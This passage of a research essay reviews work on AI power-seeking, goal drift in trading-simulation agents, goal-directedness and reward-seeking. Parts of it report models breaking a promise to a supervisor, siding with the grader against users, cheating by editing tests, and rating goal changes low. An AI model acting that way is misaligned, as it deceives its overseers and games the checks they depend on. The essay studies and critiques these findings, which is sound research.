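This second reading, which is not in their paper, leads to different predictions. In one of the paper's environments, the first of two actions leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the second to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, so about two-thirds of agents that already know their reward functions would take it. If the same agents had to choose before learning their reward functions, and wanted the highest expected reward in the long run, they would all take the first. Agents with undecided goals may therefore converge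 more than agents with fixed goals, because they all act on the same average over reward functions.

The average also depends on how the agent weighs one possible goal against another. Multiplying a reward function by 100 doesn't change what an agent with that function would do, but it makes the function count 100 times as much in the average. Being undecided doesn't determine these weights, so the agent has to set them some other way.

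Turner now sees little practical value in the original results. In a 2023 note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post about them, he called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", though correct in its narrow technical claims. He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection to using POWER to predict a trained agent's goals. It is weaker when designers explicitly reward a system for preparing for unknown tasks.

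*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that gets extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In the model, the current task ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, and an unknown new task begins from the state the agent is in. The new task is to reach a target state, which is equally likely to be any state. A target N steps away counts for γ^N, so if γ is 0.9, a target five steps away counts for 0.59. A target that the agent has made unreachable counts for nothing. The extra reward is the average over all targets.

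The researchers wanted to make agents careful. An agent carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, because its next task might be to put flowers in it. But a reward for keeping future tasks possible also gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is eating it, because its next task might involve the food. In tests in simple grid worlds, an agent with this reward did interfere with events around it.

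To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that follows a default course, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the imaginary agent could also complete it. By default the person would have eaten the food, so the agent gets no credit for taking it away. They prove that, in environments without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere. In their tests, the modified agent avoided both interference and side effects. It has a reason to preserve options that would exist by default, but no reason to gain others.

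An agent can sometimes gain options without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any suggestion. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the rest. The person with the food is in a different position, because only one person can have it.

### Options without any goal

Researchers have also designed agents that seek options without expecting to have a goal. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a measure of success that would apply to any creature or machine, so that nobody had to design a new one for each task. They noticed that many specific measures reflect how many options an agent has. More money gives a person more choices, more sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around, and Othello players do better on average when they have more moves available.

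Their measure, empowerment, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's next n actions could carry to its sensors:

E_n = max_{p(a)} I(A; S).

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I(A; S) is the number of bits that S reveals about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions. In a world without chance, the maximum equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. If the workshop agent could make eight products that look different to it, it would have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If its only sensor failed, it would have none, even if it could still make all eight. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain, empowerment measures both control and the ability to sense that control.

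An agent that maximises empowerment may be harder to satisfy than one that is waiting to learn its goal. Going from two distinguishable results to ten adds about 2.3 bits of empowerment, and so does going from ten to fifty. The waiting agent will choose only one option in the end, so if there is a limit on how much any option can be worth, extra options must eventually add very little.

Turner and colleagues think that empowerment can misjudge an agent's control. It depends on an arbitrary number of steps, and in one of their examples it keeps changing with whether that number is odd or even. It can also miss the agent's control over what happens along the way. Empowerment has a more basic limitation for predicting behaviour, because having no goal does not by itself give an agent a reason to want options, so someone has to make the agent seek empowerment.

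### Goals that follow the means

The opposite case resembles Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, used the fable against utilitarianism. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the fox from the grapes does no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them. Elster calls this change in wants adaptive preference formation.

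Elster was asking whether such wants should count in judging a society. They also matter for predicting behaviour, because the fox has no reason to buy a ladder. If an agent's preferences adapt completely to whatever is available, every menu will satisfy it equally well. The means-first agent ends up in a similar position, though it gets there by starting to want something it can make rather than by giving up on something it can't get.

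It matters whether the agent adapts its goals on purpose. Elster contrasts the fox, whose tastes change through a process he is unaware of, with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens argues that deliberate planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while the fox's process does not. If so, a means-first agent that adapts deliberately could be coherent. But unlike an agent that adapts automatically, it can also compare changing its goals with acquiring more means. If it changes its goals only because that is easier, it may start acquiring tools when they become easier to get.

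### What more options are worth

A simple model can combine the two views. The calculations below are illustrations and do not come from the literature, except for the standard formula for the best of several random numbers.

Suppose the workshop agent can make two products with its present tools and ten with a full set. Each product's value under tomorrow's goal is an independent, uniform random number between 0 and 1. The chance that all n products are worth less than x is x^n, so the best of them is worth n/(n + 1) on average. That is 0.67 for two products and 0.91 for ten, so the full set adds 0.24.

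The average gain is the same for agents that already know their goals, if those goals are equally varied. But some of these agents would gain a lot from the full set, and others nothing, because they already have the tools for their favourite product. If the tools cost 0.1, every undecided agent that cares about tomorrow's goal would buy them, compared with 63 per cent of the agents that know their goals. At 0.3, no undecided agent would buy them, but 36 per cent of the others would. Being undecided therefore makes agents agree about what options are worth, without raising the average value. As a result, undecided agents converge on gaining options when these are cheap and on forgoing them when they are expensive.

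Each further option adds less, so going from ten products to a hundred adds only 0.08. Gallow also points out that a longer menu takes more effort to consider and may cause resentment among those with shorter ones. If considering each product subtracts 0.01, the agent does best with nine and would turn down a tenth even if it were free.

These limits depend on the assumption that no product can be worth more than 1. Suppose instead that the values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which has no upper limit. The best of two products is then worth 1.5 on average, the best of ten 2.9 and the best of a hundred 5.2. The agent would keep gaining from new options, but each one would add less than the last. Thorstad thinks fears of catastrophe depend on extreme power-seeking. Because these gains shrink, uncertainty about future goals gives little support to power-seeking of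 that kind, unless an agent expects that a few rare options could be enormously better than the rest.

Now suppose that there is a chance q that the agent will fit tomorrow's goal to its means. It will then satisfy that goal to the same degree, c, with either set of tools. The expected value of having n options is

qc + (1 − q) × n/(n + 1),

so the full set adds (1 − q) × 0.24. The value of c makes no difference. If the agent fits 80 per cent of its goals to its means, the tools add only about 0.05. At a price of 0.1, it buys them only if it fits fewer than about 59 per cent. An affordable-loss rule could also limit what it pays, but would not change what the tools are worth to it.

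The weak point is the assumption that c stays the same. An agent that chose the most impressive project its tools allowed would probably find a better one with the full set. Choosing goals to fit the available tools reduces the value of options only if the agent would be about as satisfied with a modest project as with an impressive one.

### Present goals and later goals

Now suppose the agent cares only about its current goal, rather than the one it will have when it chooses, and that the tools take ten days to arrive. If the goal has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each day, it has a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of lasting until they arrive. If an unrelated goal replaces it, the product the agent chooses will be worth 0.5 on average by the old goal, whether the agent chooses from two products or ten. The tools therefore add 0.35 × 0.24, or about 0.08. If they arrived in two days, they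 would add about 0.20.

An agent that cares about its later goals still gains 0.24, because it doesn't matter to this agent which goal it has when the tools arrive. But if it can edit its own goals, then like Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, it could instead adopt one that is easy to satisfy, and it would not need the tools. The case for acquiring options is therefore strongest for an agent that wants to satisfy its future goals but cannot choose them, such as an assistant waiting for its user's next request.

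An agent that adapts its goals to its means but cares only about its current goal may even want to avoid new options. For example, an agent making a bench has reason to refuse canvas and rope if having them would lead it to abandon the bench and make a hammock.

The table gives the average gain from going from two options to ten after a ten-day wait. In the bottom row, the agent fits all its goals to its means.

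| | Cares only about its present goal | Cares about the goals it will have later |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals independent of its means** | 0.08, and less with a longer wait | 0.24, however long the wait |
| **Goals fitted to its means** | 0, or a loss if new means would displace the goal | 0, if a modest project satisfies it as well as a grand one |

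## Do language-model agents hold to goals when they plan?

Most language-model agents get their goals from someone else's requests. An agent that keeps to the goal it receives behaves much like the fixed-goal agents in the theorems until the task ends. If it loses the goal partway through, it may never finish plans that served that goal, including any plan to gather resources.

### How a language model runs as an agent

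A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to a program that carries out actions such as searching the web or editing a file. A prompt states the goal and lists the available actions. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the transcript, and the model reads the whole transcript and writes its next action. In the simplest version, the only record of the goal is a few sentences at the top of this growing transcript.

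Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In one of their examples, an agent has to identify an actress and then use her name to find something else. Its first search, about a film, identifies her, but it then runs three more searches about that film instead of moving on. In a team of agents, an agent assigned to check answers may keep rejecting good answers.

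Shen and colleagues trained a second model to watch the agent and intervene when it strayed. This raised scores across seven question-answering benchmarks by 6.66 points, and the second model intervened less than once per task on average. Without the extra training, the second model raised scores by 1.84 points. The gain suggests that the agents sometimes failed at tasks they were able to do, though the second model can also help by contributing better ideas.

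### Finding the goal on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, on a task simple enough to check every move. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from empty rooms to mazes. All of the model's moves on empty grids were optimal, meaning they lay on a shortest route, but the share fell to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes.

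Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. The maze-solving network that often headed for the top-right corner would probably have failed this test. GPT-OSS-20B behaved more like an agent that pursues the goal wherever it is, but with limited skill.

The model also picked up keys it did not need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. In another test, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a small example of an agent seeking a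 means it does not need.

The researchers then examined the model with probes, which are small networks trained to read information from another network's activations. A probe labelled about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than from weak pursuit of the goal.

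Some of that agreement must be due to chance, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the recovered map, so the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid. Editing the activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear how much the model relies on the information the probes found.

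### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Under one definition they criticise, by MacDermott and others, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises that function. A mouse that runs straight to the cheese scores highly for wanting cheese. But if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting some, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random.

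Rajcic and Søgaard accept that technical changes could deal with cases like this. They think the harder problem is deciding which goal to test for. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals fit the same run through the maze. Adding a second mouse makes the test harder, since each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become intractable. Looking inside the agent does not avoid the problem, because researchers still have to specify the goals they are looking for. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness only measures how well a formal model fits the system.

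Behaviour alone often cannot show whether an agent does not want something or is unable to get it. Arghal and colleagues' method helps to separate the two by comparing the agent's moves with what it seems to believe. Everitt and others have proposed another method, which is to measure an agent's abilities on separate tasks and then how fully it uses them. They found that goal-directedness measured this way differs from performance and is fairly consistent across tasks.

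Neither method settles exactly what the mouse wants. The probes, for example, could only sort squares into categories the researchers had chosen. But predicting behaviour doesn't require a complete answer. If someone replaces the cheese with bread, a mouse that wants cheese should lose interest, while one that is merely hungry should still go for the bread. The useless key likewise separated an agent that only wants to reach the goal from one that also likes collecting keys. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a single score, but a weaker reason to reject tests of how an agent responds to particular changes.

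### Looking ahead or choosing step by step

An agent has to look ahead to see why it might want more resources. If the workshop agent considers only its next step, it will not order timber that takes a week to arrive.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that language models reasoning step by step are greedy in this sense. A greedy agent in state s chooses

π(s) = argmax_a r(s, a),

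the action a with the highest immediate score r, whatever happens afterwards. The researchers tested this on questions that require following a chain of links through a database of facts. They mostly used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and compared three ways of choosing a path:

- greedy choice, one link at a time
- beam search, which keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by their scores so far
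- lookahead, which simulates a few further steps before choosing.

Greedy accuracy fell quickly as the chains got longer. Beam search helped only a little, while lookahead stayed more accurate. Errors usually began at the first step, where the greedy and beam methods often took a link that looked good but led nowhere useful. All three methods did about equally well when forced to take a correct first step, and all three failed when forced to take a bad one.

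Wang and colleagues also prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the workshop agent has one long board. Sawing it up for a toy scores 2 today and drying it scores 1, but only a dry board can become a boat, which scores 100. The greedy agent saws up the board, and its loss grows without limit as the boat's score increases.

The proof relies on scores that leave out future consequences. If the score for drying the board accounted for the boat, the greedy agent would dry the board. Whether a language model is short-sighted therefore depends on whether its evaluation of a next step includes where that step leads. A model that writes out and compares several plans before acting is also not choosing purely greedily.

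There is some evidence that models plan several moves ahead. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves on a grid from the model's activations. The decoder got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model reasoned about the grid, and 66.5 per cent using activations from afterwards. For sequences of five moves or more, the earlier activations gave better predictions. With them, the decoder got all five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model seems to form a rough plan early and then concentrate on the next move, though the plan is so weakly represented that the decoder usually gets it wrong.

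*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) suggests one reason why early steps go wrong. Training on human text should teach a model to plan whole passages. But in use, the model continues a human's prompt with its own text, and this mixture differs from its training text.

None of these studies compares means-first with goal-first planning, because the researchers always supply the goal. Greedy choice also differs from means-first choice, because a greedy agent has a goal and looks only one step towards it, while a means-first agent could plan months ahead once it had picked a project. Researchers could test for means-first planning directly by giving an agent an inventory of oak boards and hinges and asking it to make something worthwhile. They could then see whether it picks a project it can finish with its stock or asks for more material, and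 whether its choice changes when the inventory does.

### Drift in a trading simulation

The best-known test of goal drift puts a language model in charge of a fictional investment fund. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks fell into two groups, one suited to each goal. The drift score was how far the share of the budget invested in line with the goal fell below the share in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2.

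In one experiment, models told either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to switch. All four models drifted, with scores ranging from 0.51 to 0.93 under the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 under the emissions goal. The drift almost disappeared when the prompt stressed that the assigned goal was the model's "one and only goal". Some of it may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since real fund managers are supposed to listen to their stakeholders.

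In another experiment, more relevant to instrumental convergence, Arike and colleagues tested whether an instrumental goal could take over as the final one. The models first had to make money as a step towards reducing emissions, then switch to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the money-making phase lasted, the more the models drifted. GPT-4o mini had drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model, showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it sometimes failed to sell stocks left over from the first phase. The other models made this mistake more often than they bought the wrong stocks.

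To find out why, the researchers replaced the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. They then restored the phase but replaced the model's own actions with random strings. The more random strings the transcript contained, the worse the model did afterwards. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

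If this explanation is right, a trading agent can keep making money after it no longer has a reason to, without valuing money for its own sake. While the transcript lasts, an observer might not be able to tell this habit from a new final goal. But a habit that comes from the transcript should disappear when the agent starts afresh, while a new final goal might persist.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

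Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted during 30 quarters of pressure.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini completed a 32-quarter temporary phase and ten more quarters before the handover. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within the next ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell old holdings.

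Most of these models identified the right goal but failed to act on it fully, so it would be an exaggeration to say that they had adopted a new one. Unclear instructions can also produce behavior that looks like drift. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the prompt made clear that its budget included the stocks it already held. But the takeover experiments already used that clearer prompt, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of the drift.

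Menon and colleagues also changed the goal halfway through. After the models had spent 15 quarters maximising profits, the researchers rewrote the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on maximising profits, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Sonnet switched to the new goal. The models that carried on may have been preserving their original goal, or they may only have been copying their own earlier behaviour.

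Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the models had to rank insured patients first while messages urged them to rank by medical need. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had been pressured for a time, only Qwen3 still drifted much. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may have made recovery easier. The corresponding trading experiment also used a single GPT-4o mini transcript, and a peculiarity of that transcript may have made the drift unusually hard to recover from.

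### Abandoned plans and misapplied plans

A drift score doesn't distinguish an agent that drops its plan from one that applies the plan to the wrong thing. If the workshop agent plans to varnish a chair, it could start sawing instead, or it could varnish the table. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tries to measure these failures separately.

Arjmandi's agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules players have to discover. A language model proposes goals and actions, and ordinary code decides which proposals to accept. One component stores the current plan outside the model, and another keeps each goal attached to the object it concerns. Removing the plan store raised the rate of abandoned plans from 0 to 100 per cent, while the rate of misapplied plans stayed at 0. Removing the component that attaches goals to objects changed neither rate, because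 the code still checked each action's target.

The jump to 100 per cent is less dramatic than it sounds, because the code scored the agent without a plan store against a plan the agent never saw, the one the complete system would have made. The experiment shows that the plan store made the agent follow plans, but not that a language model will abandon a plan it has made for itself. It also used only three runs per condition on one game, and only two of the three runs without a plan store had a usable score. The agent completed no levels in any of the project's 52 runs.

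The distinction between misapplied and abandoned plans is still useful for interpreting other studies. An agent that varnishes the table by mistake may still have the goal of varnishing the chair, so a misapplied plan is no evidence that its goal has changed. An abandoned plan is at best weak evidence, since the agent might have found a better way to reach the same goal.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

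Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing something different each time. They divide a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

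Suppose an agent has to cut boards to 100 cm. If it always cuts them at 103 cm, its squared bias is 3² = 9, and its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. If it cuts half of them at 97 cm and half at 103 cm, the average is right, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. The total error is the same, but the error-incoherence is now 1.

The researchers applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

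When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones had higher error-incoherence, even though both were about equally accurate. So the trend doesn't seem to be due only to harder questions taking longer. The reason isn't clear, but it could lie in the questions themselves, if a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can.

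As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the target before they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

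Hägele and colleagues take these results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, yet it would hardly ever miss its target and could be extremely good at pursuing a goal its makers disliked.

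One of the researchers agreed in the discussion that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised summary by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. In a further reply, the team defended the measure by arguing that if a model's remaining errors differ every time, they are less likely to add up to the pursuit of one bad goal. The argument is reasonable for errors on tasks with a known target, but it doesn't establish whether the model has goals.

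Error-incoherence is an especially poor guide to whether goals are fixed. The agent that cuts boards at 97 and 103 cm may want exactly 100 cm every time but have a shaky hand. The workshop agent, meanwhile, might care about making toys only when it rains. If someone asks it for a chair on 30 wet days and it makes a toy each time, its error-incoherence is 0, even though its goals change with the weather. The measure compares repeated attempts at the same task in much the same conditions, so it can easily miss goals that depend on context.

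### Day-long tasks

Current agents can finish long tasks, which is evidence against the more pessimistic readings of these studies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. An agent that lost its goal after 16 steps could not do this. Arike and colleagues warned in 2025 that their test was too simple for comparing future models.

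Agents still fail at long tasks, often for reasons other than a change of goal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies 6,967 mistakes from failed runs on software and computer-use tasks, attributing 45 per cent to faulty actions and 24 per cent to faulty planning. When no error message appeared, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven.

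*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines tasks that a model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Across 11 model families, failures came more from gradually departing from the usual successful sequence of steps than from a single early mistake. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the first step almost entirely determines the outcome, but early mistakes may have been harder to recover from in their database questions than in tasks where an agent can go back and try another tool. In either case, an agent could keep the goal of completing the task throughout and still fail.

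A task with no natural end, such as running a business, may be a harder test of whether an agent keeps to its goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop of unproductive behaviour and rarely recovers. These breakdowns have no clear connection to the model running out of room for its transcript.

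Agents may find it easier to stick to a programming task because every failed test shows them that the work isn't finished. Their success on such tasks is good evidence that they can hold an assigned goal for a day with frequent feedback on their progress, but weaker evidence that they could do so for a year with little feedback. Because people assign the goals in these tasks, this success doesn't show whether training gives models lasting preferences or a desire for reward.

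## Does training make a model's goals more fixed?

Training might turn a model's loose tendencies into any of three firm ones. The model could acquire stable preferences over outcomes, as the workshop agent would if it came to want chairs no matter who was watching. It could acquire a habit of pleasing the grader, the program or person that scores its work during training. A workshop agent with this habit would make whatever it thought the inspector would pass. Or the model could acquire a disposition to adopt whatever goal it is given, in which case the workshop agent would make a chair for one customer and a boat for the next. All three agents would make the same chair if a customer ordered one and the inspector liked chairs.

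Training can produce a firmer goal in simple cases. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows a small agent as it learns to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. The maze-solving network that often ran to the corner had no chance to learn this last behavior, because its cheese was always in the same region during training.

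### From pairwise choices to utilities

Researchers don't know in advance what goals a language model might have, so Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models what they preferred. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the order reversed, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

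They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome x has a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If a chair has a mean of 1, a boat has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the chair 84 per cent of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict the answers, the closer the model is to having one utility function.

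Across 23 models, the fit improved with general ability, as measured by MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. More capable models also gave more decisive answers, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of random triples formed a cycle. More capable models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utilities, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, they rated a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election at roughly the probability-weighted average of their ratings for the individual candidates.

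These findings support the coherence argument's conclusion more than its reasoning. According to the argument, agents will become coherent because incoherence makes them lose things they value, but the study did not subject the models to such losses. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which they suspect is because the models learned from overlapping text. A model could become consistent by learning to predict consistent people. The study also compared finished models of different ability and did not follow any one model's preferences through training.

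### What the fitted utilities can hide

A good fit is compatible with some preferential gaps. For example, a model might always pick a good cradle over a scratched one but choose at random between either cradle and a violin. If the cradles have means of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the violin has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10, the formula predicts that the model will pick the good cradle over the violin 52 per cent of the time and the scratched cradle over the violin 48 per cent of the time. Both are close to the actual 50 per cent. This does not work if there is also a scratched violin, because with such a wide spread the formula would predict a nearly random choice between the two violins, even if the model always picks the good one. The results are therefore better evidence against gaps between large classes of outcomes than against isolated gaps.

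Pooling answers can also hide preferences that depend on context. If the workshop agent prefers toys on wet days and chairs on dry ones, and someone asks it equally often in each kind of weather, the pooled answers will look like indifference. One of Mazeika and colleagues' results suggests that the way of asking matters. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet they note that the same model may deny favouring any country if asked outright. They think the choices reveal values that don't show up in its direct answers. The model may instead have no single exchange rate between lives, and each kind of question may produce its own. Fitting utilities separately in a casual chat, a coding task and a business simulation would help decide between these explanations.

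The results on time discounting pose a more specific problem for fixed goals. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, and found that GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.2t when it is t months away. It takes $1,000 now over $1,500 in six months, which it values at $682. But if both payments are two years further off, it values them at about $172 and $214 and prefers the larger one. If it keeps applying the same rule, it will switch to the $1,000 as the date approaches. Exponential discounting would not produce this reversal, and it fitted larger models less well. More capable models may therefore have preferences that are more consistent at any one moment but still change predictably over time.

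Stated preferences must also affect behaviour before either argument applies to them. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but a maximiser would do it every time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as the goal-preservation argument predicts. However, giving a future a low rating in a questionnaire is different from acting to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that the models resist such changes.

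### Setting the grader against the user

A model that wants to please its grader may look as if it shares its developers' aims, because graders usually reward what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. One example concerned two equivalent ways of building a list in Python.
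2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

Suppose a copy that believes the grader likes the first style uses it 80 per cent of the time, while a copy that believes users like it uses it 30 per cent of the time. The gap of 50 percentage points measures how much more the grader's preferences influence the model than the users' preferences do. The documents have to describe both parties' preferences, because in early trials models that learned one party's preference assumed the others shared it.

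The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. When the documents set these other parties against one another, the results changed much less between versions, so getting better at absorbing documents does not fully explain the shift toward the grader.

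A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on who it thought wanted honesty. It broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

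Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

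This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit of pleasing the grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain on more realistic programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as dependent on the setting. For example, a model may seek reward on a coding task that resembles its training but not in ordinary conversation.

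For the coherence argument, a model like this could have one utility function and value only approval. Its preference for honesty would change with its beliefs about what earns approval, much as the workshop agent's preference for chairs changes with the market if it wants only money. Whether the instrumental convergence argument applies depends on why the model wants approval. If it wants approval for its own sake, it has reason to influence the grader, but if it cares only about its score on the present task, it has no use for resources that arrive after the scoring. If it seeks approval to keep training from changing some other goal, it already has a lasting goal to protect. The experiments do not distinguish these motives.

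### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Training can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised to describe natural selection. If a trait passes unchanged from one round to the next, the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is how much the answer gets repeated, and bars mark averages. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when answers with the trait tend to get repeated more.

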